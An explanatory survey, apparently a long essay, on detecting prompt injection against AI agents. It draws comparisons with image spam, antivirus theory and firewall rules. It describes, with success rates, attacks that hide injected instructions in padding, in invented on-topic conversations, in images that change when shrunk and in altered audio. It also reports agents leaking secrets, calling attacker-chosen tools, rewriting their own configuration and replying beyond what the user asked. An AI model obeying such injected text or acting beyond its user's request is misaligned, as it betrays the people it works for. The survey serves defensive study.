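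Training data can correct such an imbalance once someone notices it. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) trained a detector that flagged 65.2% of a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. Adding similar prompts to the training data lowered the figure to 0.6%. The main part of the detector adds up weights for words and word pairs, much like Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter, so in principle harmless padding can cancel out evidence of an attack in the same way. The detector also checks whether an email asks for an action that the user did not request. Adding harmless words doesn't remove such a request, but it may still lower the combined score.

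Ordinary text can hide an attack from a detector, as the strange strings do. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) placed an injected instruction inside a harmless document and found that the document pushed the score of one detector, ProtectAI's second version, towards zero. Meaningless padding of the same length raised the score, so length can't explain the drop, and the detector must have treated the harmless document as evidence of safety. In *Prompt Overflow* (2026), by contrast, blank placeholder filler often hid an attack from a small version of Meta's Prompt Guard better than filler that resembled reasoning. One injection scored 0.05 with the placeholders and 0.66 with the reasoning-like filler. Meaningless filler can hardly be evidence of safety, so some detectors evidently miss attacks for other reasons.

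Padding is sometimes unnecessary because the detector already gives the injected instruction a low score. *Confidently Wrong* also tested the detectors on an injected instruction in inoffensive words. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 scored it 0.001 on its own and 0.005 inside a document, on a scale that ends at 1.

When a detector does find evidence of harm in a prompt, changing how it combines its scores can keep added harmless text from hiding that evidence. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested a detector of harmful requests that scores each token and takes the average. Appending harmless sentences to a request lowered the average from 7.86 to −3.8, well below the threshold. Ordinary harmless prompts scored around −23.7, however, so with the threshold lowered to −18 the detector caught every padded request, with up to 256 added sentences, at a false positive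 rate of 1%. A weighted average that gives nearly all the weight to the most harmful tokens worked even better, and its score stayed at 57 however many sentences were added.

That design has the same logic as Herzog and colleagues' use of the largest value, but the guarantee is weaker than it looks in a language model, because a token's score can depend on the text before it. Padding at the end may leave a harmful token's score unchanged, but a well-chosen introduction could lower it.

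A cruder form of the same remedy is to split a document into pieces and flag the whole document if any piece looks malicious. Harmless text in one piece then can't lower the score of another. However, *LongPIBench* (2026), a test of prompt injection in long documents, tried several piece sizes and found that no detector balanced false alarms and misses well at any of them.

Surrounding text can also be legitimate evidence that a passage is harmless. A strictly monotonic detector that flags an injection must also flag every security newsletter that quotes it, because only the surrounding text shows that it is a quotation. Malware detectors perform 13% worse when they ignore evidence that a file is harmless, and the loss could well be larger for language, because the effect of a sentence depends so much on the sentences around it.

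### Padding and persuasion in a trained model

Developers don't build a score and threshold into a trained model, so adding harmless text doesn't directly move a score past a threshold. Surrounding text can still affect whether the model obeys an injection. The question is whether that text has to be relevant, as persuasion would require, or whether any harmless text will work.

In the *LongPIBench* test closest to pure padding, a model reviewed an academic paper containing a hidden order to award a high score. The paper, order and model stayed the same, and only the amount of harmless text varied: the abstract alone, the abstract with two more sections, or the full paper. Models with no defence, or with a simple warning in the prompt, were vulnerable at every length. Defences that worked on short inputs let more attacks through as the text grew. Dilution is the natural explanation, since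 the order never changed. But the result covers different kinds of defence, and a separate detector would weaken with length for the reasons above, so it is only indirect evidence about learned resistance.

The evidence that relevance helps an injection succeed is more direct. *TopicAttack* (2025) observes that injections often fail because they are unrelated to the text around them. It therefore inserts an invented conversation that begins with the page's topic and moves step by step to the attacker's order. This succeeded more than 90% of the time in most tests, even against defended models. The paper plausibly attributes the success to persuasion, but the invented conversation has user and assistant turns, and a model that took them for real would be making the mistake about roles that Ye and colleagues measured.

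In *ContextLure* (2026), the attacker can read the user's earlier conversation with the assistant but not change it, and writes an injection that fits what was said. This raised the attack success rate from 20.3% to 33.8% on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for agents that use tools. Banking tasks were the worst affected, with a rise from 52.3% to 74.7%. Success also varied by model, from 11.2% for GLM-5.1 to 41.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A stranger who sends an email usually hasn't seen the conversation, so most email attackers would know less than the attacker in this test.

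These two attacks work differently from the one on Cylance. The game strings had no connection with the malware, and a spammer's good words need none with the pills being advertised, because they only have to lower the total suspicion score. The text added in *TopicAttack* and *ContextLure* has to make the injected instruction seem to belong where it appears, which changes how the model reads the instruction itself. A detector that counted only the strongest evidence of an attack would stop padding with unrelated content, but it would do little against a well-prepared instruction, which would no longer look suspicious.

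A trained model would need a different kind of monotonicity, in which nothing in an email can increase the authority of the email's own instructions. Training a model to answer as if the injection were absent makes this more likely but does not guarantee it. A developer also cannot simply stop the email from influencing the answer, because the user asked about the email.

Some attackers only need to influence a decision within the user's task. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) studies injections that do this while leaving the task itself unchanged. A hotel's web page could tell a booking agent that competing hotels are full, for example. With a defence that detects and removes injected text, 2.4% of attacks on the agent's goal succeeded, compared with 9.5% of attacks on what the agent observed and 12.1% of attacks on its record of the task's state. Limiting which tools the agent could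 use hardly helped, as 15.4% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 17.0% without any defence. The agent mostly used the intended tools, with values that the attacker had chosen.

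## Moving the message from text into images and sound

Benign-feature padding hides suspicious words among harmless ones. A sender can also move the suspicious words from the text into a picture or recording, which the reader understands just as well.

### Image spam

In 2006 and 2007 spammers sent large numbers of messages in which the advertisement was a picture of text. Many promoted a cheap share that the sender hoped to sell once the price rose. The image often had a few harmless sentences below it, and a word-based filter could score only those sentences and the headers. If the fifteen most informative words each had a spam probability of 0.2, the formula in Graham's filter would put the chance of spam at about one in a billion.

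Share tips suited this method well because the picture hid the words and the message needed no link. Readers could buy the shares through their own brokers, whereas Storm's pharmacy advertisements needed a link.

Image spam put its message in an image, which the recipient could read and the filter couldn't. The filter correctly interpreted everything it could read, so the attack didn't depend on a parser differential, and a stricter parser would not have helped.

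Filter developers responded with optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a picture of text into words that the old filter can score. They also stored fingerprints of known spam images and relied more on the reputation of the sending computer. Spammers then added specks, wavy lines and uneven colours to confuse the OCR, and changed a few pixels in every copy so that no two files had the same fingerprint.

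Spammers could distort an image only so far, because a person still had to be able to read the advertisement. Distortion also did not improve the sender's reputation. Reputation filtering was therefore probably the main reason image spam declined, although this is inferred from how the defences work, not measured.

### Detectors that read one channel

A web agent, a program in which a model operates a browser, can receive a page as HTML, a screenshot or both. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested injection detectors on 1,414 pages with the injection in the HTML and 2,682 screenshots with the injection in a pop-up. The table gives the share of attacks that each detector caught in each set.

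| Detector | Reads | Injection in HTML | Injection in screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe | HTML | 94.8% | 0% |
| SuperAgent-Guard-4b | Text | 61.7% | 0% |
| PromptArmor | Text | 99.0% | 87.9% |
| WebAgentGuard-8b | Both | 84.7% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.4, used as a detector | Both | 100% | 99.6% |
| WARD-2b | Both | 100% | 100% |

BrowseSafe's 0% doesn't reflect the quality of its training, because the injection was never in its input. PromptArmor caught more injections but was no better than guessing. Its accuracy was only 49.8% on the screenshot set, half of which was harmless, so it must have flagged about 88% of the harmless pages too.

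Conversely, a detector that looks only at screenshots misses an instruction in the HTML that the browser never displays.

WARD's perfect scores come from the team that built it. Its training data included pop-ups, though on different websites and with different designs from those in the tests. The researchers say it may miss changes to individual pixels that steer the agent without spelling out words. They consider this attack less practical because the attacker needs access to the agent's model, or a similar one, as well as control over how the page is drawn. OCR wouldn't help against it either, since there is no text to recover.

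### Pictures that change when they shrink

An application often shrinks a large picture before the model reads it. The simplest method keeps one pixel from each block of, say, four by four pixels and discards the rest. An attacker who knows which pixels survive can change only those, about 6% of the picture, to spell out an instruction in the small version. The changed pixels look like faint noise at full size. Other methods average neighbouring pixels, so the attacker has to work out values that produce the right average.

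Even a detector with excellent OCR will miss the instruction if it examines the original image. Unlike image spam, this attack is a parser differential, because the detector and the model both read the image but at different sizes. A simple remedy is for the application to give the detector exactly the picture that the model will receive, or to reject pictures that would need shrinking.

### Whether a model obeys a picture

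Spam filters could not judge pictures until developers added a way to process them. A multimodal model can already process pictures or sound as well as text, but it may not have been trained to treat instructions in pictures or sound as untrusted.

Test results so far are mixed. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six models two harmless but conflicting instructions, such as to write about a cat and to write about a dog, one as text and the other as a picture of text. Each model followed picture instructions almost perfectly when no text conflicted with them. When the two conflicted, the models followed the text 2 to 300 times as often as the picture.

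The researchers used this preference as a defence. An application turns every untrusted email or web page into a picture of its text before the model reads it, but leaves the user's request as text. Spammers put words into pictures to get past filters, while this defence does so to weaken attacks. To test it, the researchers combined successful attacks from two automated methods and from 144 hours of work by seven human experts. They tried every attack on banking tasks from AgentDojo, both as text and as pictures, and counted a task as broken if any attack worked.

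| Model | ASR, text | ASR, picture |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 97.8% |

The defence helped some weak models a great deal but barely helped the two strongest. Applying the same conversion to programming tasks reduced the share that GPT-5.4 mini solved from 66% to 56%, because one misread character can ruin a change to a program. The defence offers no protection when the attacker's content is already a picture.

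Zhang's team attributes the preference to training. Developers teach models to follow instructions almost entirely with text, while pictures appear as something to describe. Training the open model Qwen3.5-9B to follow instructions raised the success rate of text injections from 2.4% to 69.0%, but that of picture injections only from 0% to 4.8%. When the team trained three other models on harmless instructions in pictures, the success rate of picture injections rose by 13 to 19 percentage points.

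The models therefore resisted malicious instructions in images partly because they failed to follow image instructions of any kind. A developer can remove this resistance by accident. An agent that works from screenshots may well need to act on what it sees there, and training it to do so could make it easier to hijack.

In *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), the model has to answer a question about a scanned document, and the attacker adds one line of text at the top of the image. In one test, the attacker wants personal data that the system message tells the model to keep secret. In the other, the attacker wants the model to call a particular tool, and the attack counts as a success only if the function name and every argument are exactly right.

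Describing the attacker's goal in plain words mostly failed, which agrees with Zhang's results. For tool calls, it worked in 0% of cases on Claude Opus 4.7, 9% on GPT-5.5 and 18% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It never extracted personal data from any of the three.

The new attack instead gives the model the opening words of the answer the attacker wants and asks it to start there, so the model can obey and still answer the user's question afterwards. A second model rewrites the line after each failure, for up to 1,600 attempts. This raised the success rate for tool calls to 47%, 47% and 85%, and for personal data to 90%, 99% and 99%.

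An attacker who can't test the victim's model still has a reasonable chance of success with pictures developed on another model. Of the pictures that worked on Claude Opus 4.7 in the tool test, 43% also worked on GPT-5.5 and 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Adding a picture can also make an attack succeed where text alone fails. The same team simulated OpenClaw, an AI agent, in a public channel of the chat service Discord, where its instructions warned it against injections. The attacker wanted it to overwrite one of its own configuration files, which the agent loads into its system message every time it starts. Text alone never worked on GPT-5.5 and worked in 32% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding a picture raised the success rates to 90% and 100%. The researchers then repeated the attack once on a real OpenClaw agent, and content from a stranger's picture became part of its system message, the text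 it trusts most.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with Zhang's 16.7% for GPT-5.5 because the tasks and attackers differed. Both results could be true if models give instructions in a picture less authority than instructions in text, but still enough for an attacker who keeps adjusting the picture to succeed.

### Resistance learned from text

A model that has learned to distrust instructions in an email might also distrust them in a picture of that email. Chen and colleagues found this in their SecPO model, which they had trained only against text injections. They attacked it with the *Repeat-After-Me* method, which two of them had helped develop.

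| Attack goal, up to 1,600 attempts | No training | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal personal data | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Call a tool | 96% | 77% | 0% |
| Take over the simulated OpenClaw | 80% | 92% | 0% |

SecPO answered 95.2% of harmless document questions correctly, compared with 96.0% before training, so it had not simply stopped reading pictures. Its resistance to injections in pictures surprised the researchers, who had not aimed for it. But Meta-SecAlign, also trained only on text, did little better than the untrained model, so training on text evidently doesn't guarantee this resistance.

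One likely reason for the difference is that Meta-SecAlign trained on simple static attacks, while SecPO trained on attacks strengthened by a search. A model trained on instructions in many disguises may rely less on their exact form. The researchers didn't test this explanation. Their evidence for pictures covers only one model and one attack method. If each goal had 100 tasks, as in the original *Repeat-After-Me* tests, the true rate could be up to about 3% despite a result of 0%.

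At OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues gave their automated attacker an image generator and required it to submit only images. In one kind of exercise, the attacker altered a limited part of a web page in a screenshot, such as an advertisement or a comment. In another, it added an image to search results or replaced a document with an image that contained an injection.

A replacement picture has to preserve the facts the user asked for, so the defending model can't earn its reward by ignoring the picture and has to learn to read it without obeying any instructions in it. One picture the attacker made is a realistic coffee shop receipt with a false web address on it. Wallace's team says the attacker has so far had less training on pictures than on text, so GPT-5.6 may be less prepared for attacks that use pictures.

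### Sound

Zhang's team repeated its experiment with speech and again found that attacks succeeded more often as text. On GPT-Audio-Mini, 27.3% of attacks succeeded as written text and 1.3% when the untrusted text was read aloud. For Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, the figures were 50.5% and 15.8%. The attacks were static, however, and the team presents the result as a proof of concept.

Jailbreaks, by contrast, often work better as audio than as text. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) compared harmful requests wrapped in a story, once as text and once as audio, on three test sets. On GPT-4o Realtime the success rate was 40–44% as text and 55–67% as audio. It also rose on Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 73–86% to 86–89%, but fell on Qwen2.5-Omni. These are older models, and the attacker was the user, so the results are weak evidence about injected instructions.

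They don't contradict Zhang's result either. Zhang's team suggests that models are less likely to obey instructions in pictures than in text, and also less likely to refuse harmful requests. If the same is true of sound, injections work less well there than in text because they need the model to obey, while jailbreaks work better because they need it not to refuse.

An attacker can also use sound that nobody notices. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) describes recordings altered using openly available models and then played to commercial voice agents. The recordings caused tool misuse with success rates of 0.58 and 0.65 on two agents. For each kind of misbehaviour, the researchers had selected 50 recordings that already worked on the open models, so these figures measure how well a working attack transfers.

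The agents' names suggest that they run the models used to prepare the attack, or close relatives, which would make transfer much easier. By contrast, none of the pixel changes that Chen and Tsai's team computed on small open models worked on any of the six larger models. A detector that transcribes speech, as OCR transcribed image spam, would probably miss these altered recordings because the instruction isn't spoken as words it could transcribe.

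*Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) tested a simpler attack, in which a spoken instruction plays while the user is talking. Several of the models followed it, and those with better audio perception seemed more easily affected. The paper suggests that some weaker models resisted only because they were worse at following instructions. If so, the attack might succeed more often on the next versions of those models, even with no change in training against injections.

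Background speech also prevents applications from separating content by source, as they usually do. An application can mark an email as third-party text because it arrives separately from the user's request. When a voice from a television mixes with the user's, both arrive in one recording, and the application marks all of it as the user's. A model trained to distrust third-party content would first have to work out that some of the speech wasn't the user's.

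## Proofs that perfect detection is impossible and what they leave open

When an attack gets past one detector, a better detector might have stopped it. But since the 1980s, computer scientists have proved that no detector can be right about every input, first for viruses and recently for language models. Antivirus software still blocked most of the malware it encountered. The proofs rest on assumptions that often don't hold for real filters, such as a requirement of zero errors, and some proofs fit prompt injection better than others.

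### A program that consults its own detector

The oldest of these proofs is in Fred Cohen's *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), and his *Computer Viruses* (1987) repeats it. Cohen defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs, which means changing them so that they contain a copy of it, possibly an altered one. The proof assumes a perfect detector and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose that a program D reads the text of any program and always answers correctly whether it is a virus.
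2. Write a program CV that contains D and runs it on CV's own text.
3. If D answers that CV is a virus, CV stops without infecting anything.
4. If D answers that CV is not a virus, CV infects another program.
5. D's answer is wrong in both cases, so D cannot exist.

The vendor of D can add a signature for CV, but someone can then write a new program that calls the updated detector. Cohen concluded that although any given virus can be detected, no single detector can catch them all.

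In 2000 Chess and White found an exception to the first half of that conclusion. Their virus, as Spinellis summarises it, can evolve to contain the program that is supposed to detect it. Each variant runs the detector it carries on itself and spreads only if that detector doesn't flag it. Even if a vendor writes a detector for this one virus, one of the possible variants carries that detector. If the detector flags this variant, the variant never spreads and the alarm is false, and if it doesn't, the variant spreads.

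3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) counts Cohen's result and the existence of undetectable viruses among the most important results in the classic theory. But Chess and White's virus is undetectable only if the vendor refuses to accept false alarms. A vendor that accepts them can flag every program built this way, including the variants that never spread, and hardly any legitimate program looks like that.

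Rice's theorem is more general. It says that no algorithm can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will ever finish. Suppose we take any program, suppress its output, and add a last line that prints a password. The new program prints the password if and only if the original one finishes, so a perfect detector of password-printing programs would also solve Turing's problem.

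### Viruses of limited length

Turing's proof assumes a computer with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. Spinellis showed in 2003 that perfect detection remains hard even when the virus is known in advance and has a limited length.

His virus carries a logical formula, a counter and a flag. Each new copy tries the next combination of true and false values for the formula's variables, and the flag records whether any combination so far has made the formula true. Suppose an antivirus program finds a file with the same code, the counter at its final value and the flag set to true. The file can be a descendant of the original virus only if some combination makes the formula true. A detector that could always decide correctly and quickly whether such a file is a descendant would therefore also solve the satisfiability problem, which asks whether any combination makes a given formula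 true. With 50 variables there are about 10^15 combinations, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every formula.

A detector that is allowed harmless mistakes can easily catch the same virus by flagging every file that contains the virus's copying code, whatever the values of the flag and counter. This takes time proportional to the file's length. Some of the flagged files could never have descended from the virus, but Spinellis expects users to tolerate that.

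Spinellis leaves open whether viruses could mutate so much that even a good-enough detector would flag many legitimate files. The shorter the pattern that all variants share, the more often it appears in legitimate files by chance. He estimates that an 18-gigabyte disk full of music probably contains any given four-byte pattern.

Metamorphic viruses rewrite their whole code in every copy. Augusto (2026) argues in *Metamorphism* that a virus writer can achieve this completely with a van Wijngaarden grammar, in which one set of rules generates the rules that produce the text. To recognise every variant, an antivirus program would have to decide whether a file could have come from that grammar. For some of these grammars, no program can decide this for every file, because the grammars can express anything that a computer can compute.

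That is a mathematical argument in a working paper by an independent researcher, and Augusto says that very few virus writers have the necessary mathematics. Rewording a sentence takes no mathematics, so a prompt injection is metamorphic from the start. A detector has to recognise its meaning, because the wording may never occur again.

### Screening a language model's text

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies Rice's theorem to filters on language model outputs. A provider may want to block text according to what it means or does, and that text may be a program. Rice's theorem implies that no filter can correctly sort all programs into malicious and harmless, because that depends on what they do when run.

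Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove more generally that if a model can produce any text, a filter that blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. If such an algorithm exists, the filter can run it. Conversely, anyone with a perfect filter could decide whether a text is forbidden by searching for a prompt that can produce the text and then checking the filter's decision.

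If no perfect detection algorithm exists, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, because a filter with only finitely many could be made perfect by adding a list of exceptions correcting them.

Like Cohen's proof, these results assume that texts can be any length, but real models write texts of limited length. Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers. In principle, a table could hold the right verdict for every possible text. But with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^4505 texts of 1,000 tokens, so nobody could build the table.

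Glukhov's team therefore gives a second argument for texts of limited length. The team assumes that the model can apply any reversible code to its answer and that an encoded forbidden text is still forbidden if the recipient can decode it. Any harmless-looking answer could then be a forbidden text in some code. Without information about which codes the recipient knows, a filter has to forbid everything or permit everything.

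The weak point is the assumption that any code will work. A code that turns a long forbidden recipe into "good morning" has to contain the recipe, so a recipient who knows the code learns nothing from the model. The team acknowledges that real attackers usually don't know which outputs a filter permits and would have to choose a code without that knowledge. Encrypted text usually looks like gibberish, which a filter can block, though this would also hinder some legitimate users.

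The argument applies better to data theft by prompt injection than to recipes, because the attacker writes the instruction and can choose a code he can reverse. In the attack on Slack AI, the assistant put a secret into a link. If an injection also told the assistant to encode the secret, a filter that saw only the link would have trouble noticing it, since ordinary links often contain long meaningless strings.

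Even a filter that judged every text correctly could fail if it judged them one at a time. In what Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt, an attacker obtains permitted pieces in separate conversations and combines them into a forbidden whole. Their example is ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, since many of its functions are harmless on their own. Similarly, one email could ask an assistant to save a contract in a shared folder, and a later one could ask for the folder's address. A filter that remembered the first request could catch the second, but it would need to track the effects of everything the assistant had done.

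### A filter that runs faster than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves a theorem about prompt filters that run much faster than the model they protect. The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are cryptographic puzzles that take a set amount of computing time to solve, even for someone with many computers. It also assumes that innocent prompts vary a great deal, which leaves room to hide a puzzle in one. Under these assumptions, there is a language model that can be sent harmful prompts that no significantly faster filter can tell from innocent ones, because the model has time to solve the hidden puzzle and the filter doesn't.

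The premise about speed is realistic because, as the paper points out, anyone who could run a filter as powerful as the model could use the filter in its place. But both the model and the attack are chosen to make the proof work, so the theorem doesn't show that a particular office's assistant would solve a long puzzle in an email and then obey the answer. An agent that can run code comes closer to the model in the theorem, because it could solve the puzzle with a program.

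The theorem also doesn't reach learned resistance, because a model that judges an instruction for itself has all its own computing time available.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) deals with prompt injection directly, but only with programs that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. It assumes that the rewriter leaves safe prompts unchanged and that it is continuous, meaning that nearly identical prompts come out nearly identical. Each prompt has a score for how far it makes the model misbehave, and prompts below a threshold are safe. Now take a series of safe prompts x₁, x₂, … that gets ever closer to a prompt x exactly at the threshold. If the rewriter is D, then

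D(x) = lim D(xₙ) = lim xₙ = x

so the rewriter must leave x unchanged as well. If the score also rises steeply enough beyond x, the rewriter can't bring all the unsafe prompts near x below the threshold.

This argument doesn't apply to an injection detector, because a detector isn't continuous. It can pass one prompt and block another that differs by a single word. The paper also excludes systems that may reject prompts. Real text changes in steps, one character at a time, but the paper fills the gaps between prompts with a continuous surface, so the prompt x it finds may not be text that anyone could send.

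### Mistakes that are rare enough

None of the computability proofs establishes how often a detector is wrong. Amer and colleagues state that their theorem gives no positive lower limit for the average error. A filter can misjudge infinitely many texts and still rarely make a mistake, if those texts hardly ever occur. If one misjudged text turns up once in two million messages, the next once in four million, and so on, halving each time, together they account for one message in a million.

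Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms and misses to catch a large number of viruses. More than 25 years after his proof, the antivirus in the laptop trial still caught most of the threats it met. Evans (2017) writes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that impossible "doesn't mean hopeless" and recommends solutions that work well in practice. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) compares security tools to fishing nets, which people use even though some fish get through every net.

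An average is less reassuring against an attacker who searches for the rare texts that the detector misjudges. The proofs show that such texts exist, but apart from the time-lock theorem they establish little about how easily an attacker can find one. Only tests with adaptive attackers can measure that. Amer and colleagues recommend setting a tolerated error rate for a stated use and adversary, instead of requiring that a system never produce a certain kind of text. An operator can check whether a system meets such a requirement, and a vendor can't show that it does with results from static attacks alone.

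### One sentence from two senders

The theorem of Amer and colleagues assumes a fixed set of forbidden texts, and in Glukhov's second argument the set depends on which codes the recipient knows. With prompt injection, whether a text is forbidden also depends on who sent it. "Forward the signed contract to our outside lawyers" can come from the owner of the mailbox or from a stranger who gives his own address as the lawyers'.

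When the same sentence is a legitimate instruction from one person and an attack from another, a detector that sees only the sentence has to give the same verdict both times, so it is wrong once. More computing power doesn't help. If a fraction q of the sentence's occurrences come from people with authority, the detector is wrong in at least the smaller of q and 1 − q of the cases. If one occurrence in ten is an attack, for example, the detector makes the fewest errors by passing them all, and it misses that attack. This is a lower limit on the average error, which the computability theorems don't provide.

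A related difficulty in virus detection is that everything a virus does to other programs is legitimate in some other use, so a detector that watches behaviour needs a definition of legitimate use. Cohen pointed out, for example, that a compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, counts as a virus by his definition when it compiles a new version of itself.

The application can supply part of what is missing by telling the detector where a text came from. That settles the contract example if strangers never have authority, but sometimes the owner has asked the assistant to act on her mail. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested this with 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed only in one clause, which claimed either that company rules had already authorised the assistant to send a confirmation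 or just that an automatic reply would be fine. The user had asked the assistant either to summarise the mail, in which case it should send nothing, or to reply and confirm receipt. The table shows how often the assistant sent a reply.

| Model | Summary requested, neutral email | Summary requested, claim of authority | Reply requested, neutral email | Reply requested, claim of authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
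| Llama-3.3-70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| Meta-SecAlign, trained from Llama | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Correct behaviour | 0% | 0% | about 100% | about 100% |

The false claim of authority made little difference. The models mostly failed by doing more than the user had asked, and the one trained to resist injections did this much more often. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that its training suppressed reactions only to typical injection wording, or taught it that no outside action is ever right. If the second explanation were correct, the model should have replied less often, but it replied more often.

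The two researchers also gave the emails, without the user's request, to both versions of Meta's Prompt Guard. The first version scored an email with a claim of authority above a neutral one 43% of the time and the second did so 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This is a poor measure of the detectors' quality, because they were trained to catch cruder attacks. But a better detector given only the emails would still have no information about what the user had asked for.

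Knowing the user's request isn't always enough to identify an attack either. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe an email that asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The assistant should act on the email if the approval is real, but the same text is an attack if it isn't. They conclude, in what they call an informal argument, that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate requests.

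The argument depends on the assistant being unable to check the claim. If it can look up the approval in the company's own records, it doesn't have to judge the email by its text. Where no record exists, a human clerk who received the same email would face the same uncertainty.

### Rules about actions

Rice's theorem concerns predictions about what a program will do. A monitor instead waits until another program tries to do something, then allows or stops it, so it doesn't need to predict anything. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which sequences of actions are forbidden. That is easy for a rule such as "never send mail outside the company", because the monitor only has to compare the address with a list, however the attacker worded, encoded or hid the instruction.

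Cohen had already noted that a system whose only function is to display files can't spread a virus, and he thought this might suit a mail system kept apart from other programs. But when a system can't trace exactly which data has affected which, it has to restrict more than necessary to be safe, and Cohen expected it to become less and less usable. Similarly, an email assistant that can only summarise can't be tricked into forwarding the inbox, but it also can't forward a message when the user wants it to.

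Exactly enforcing a rule also stops only what the rule covers. A rule about outgoing mail would not have stopped the leak from Slack AI, which happened through a link. Böhme gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers proved mathematically that it kept information confidential. Four years later, the Spectre attack showed that secrets could leak through small differences in running time, which the proof did not cover.

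A monitor may also have to account for who requested an action. The owner of the mailbox may want to send the contract to her outside lawyers, and a monitor that checks only the recipient's address must either block her request or allow the attacker's. It can do better if it also checks who made the request, but that information has to come from somewhere other than the model's reading of the text.

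### A model that obeys nothing it reads

A model can learn to resist prompt injection without detecting it. For example, it could treat every sentence in an email as something the sender wrote and never as an instruction to follow. If a stranger emails to ask for the contents of the inbox, the model can report the request in its summary without deciding whether it is malicious. None of the proofs rules out such a model. A model that never receives the email trivially avoids following instructions in it, so the hard part is making one that is also useful.

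Chen and colleagues aim for roughly this kind of model with SecPO. Ideally, it responds to an input containing an injection exactly as it would to the same input without the injection, and it responds to clean inputs exactly as it did before training. Because they insert the injections themselves during training, they know where each one is and can work out the desired response without a detector.

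The proofs are more relevant to the separate question of whether a finished model resists every injection. Amer and colleagues show that, if infinitely many texts are forbidden, no algorithm can always tell from a filter's code alone whether it blocks all of them. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to a trained model, because its input is limited, but a developer still can't test 10^4505 emails. Some designs, such as a program that compares an address with a list, come with a proof that they work. A network with billions of learned weights doesn't, so a developer could train a perfectly resistant model and be unable to prove it.

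The detection problem returns when the model should follow some instructions in data, such as an email, because they agree with the user's request. SecPO's problem statement excludes such instructions and assumes that the application tells the model which parts of its input to trust. The instruction hierarchy of Wallace and colleagues includes these instructions, so their model has to judge each one and can make both of a detector's mistakes, obeying an attack or ignoring a legitimate request.

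Suppose a user tells her assistant to do whatever Maria asks for in her latest email. Maria asks for a meeting room and, further down, quotes a supplier who wants future payments to go to a new bank account. If the application marks the whole email as untrusted, a SecPO model should ignore both requests, and the room won't be booked. If it marks the email as trusted, the supplier's request is trusted too. The assistant has to work out that the user's permission covers Maria's request but not the supplier's. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that models often fail to keep such requests apart. In up to 65% of cases, permission for one request carried over to another in the same message.

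## Signature updates, virtual patches and retraining

Every filter and model misses some attacks, so it matters how quickly someone can correct a miss. Antivirus and firewall vendors can send out a new rule within hours of seeing a new attack. A developer who wants a language model to resist a new kind of injection usually has to retrain it, which takes longer and can change how the model handles unrelated tasks.

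### From a sample to a rule

An antivirus vendor starts with a malicious file sent in by a customer or an automatic collection system. An analyst or a program finds a pattern, called a signature, that the file contains and harmless files lack. The vendor tests the signature on related malware to see how many variants it catches, and on a large collection of ordinary software to see whether it flags anything by mistake. Customers' computers then download the signature automatically, and nothing else on them has to change.

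Firewall rules go through much the same cycle, but the people who write them can start from the flaw in the application instead of a sample. A virtual patch is a filter rule that blocks attacks on a known flaw without fixing it. If the rule writer can work out what every attack on the flaw must contain, the rule also covers attacks that nobody has tried yet. Operators use virtual patches to gain time, because repairing the software requires a fixed version, they have to find every copy they run, and installing the fix may break something else.

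### Log4Shell and the React flaw

Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to write their logs. Until December 2021 it also evaluated expressions in the text it logged, and one kind could make it load and run code from another computer. An attacker only had to get a program to log such an expression, and web servers routinely log text that visitors control, such as the name of their browser. The flaw became known as Log4Shell (CVE-2021-44228).

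Graham-Cumming and Martinho reconstruct the first attacks from the records of Cloudflare, the firewall vendor, in *Exploitation of Log4j CVE-2021-44228 before public disclosure*. The table lists these attacks alongside the work on Log4j itself.

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November | An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reports the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j |
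| 1 December | Cloudflare's network receives three attempts to exploit or scan for the flaw |
| 5 December | Log4j's developers merge a fix into their code |
| 9 December, 14:25 UTC | Somebody discloses the flaw on Twitter |
| 9 December, 14:34 UTC | Cloudflare's network receives the first attempt after disclosure |
| 10 December | Cloudflare announces that it has updated its firewall |
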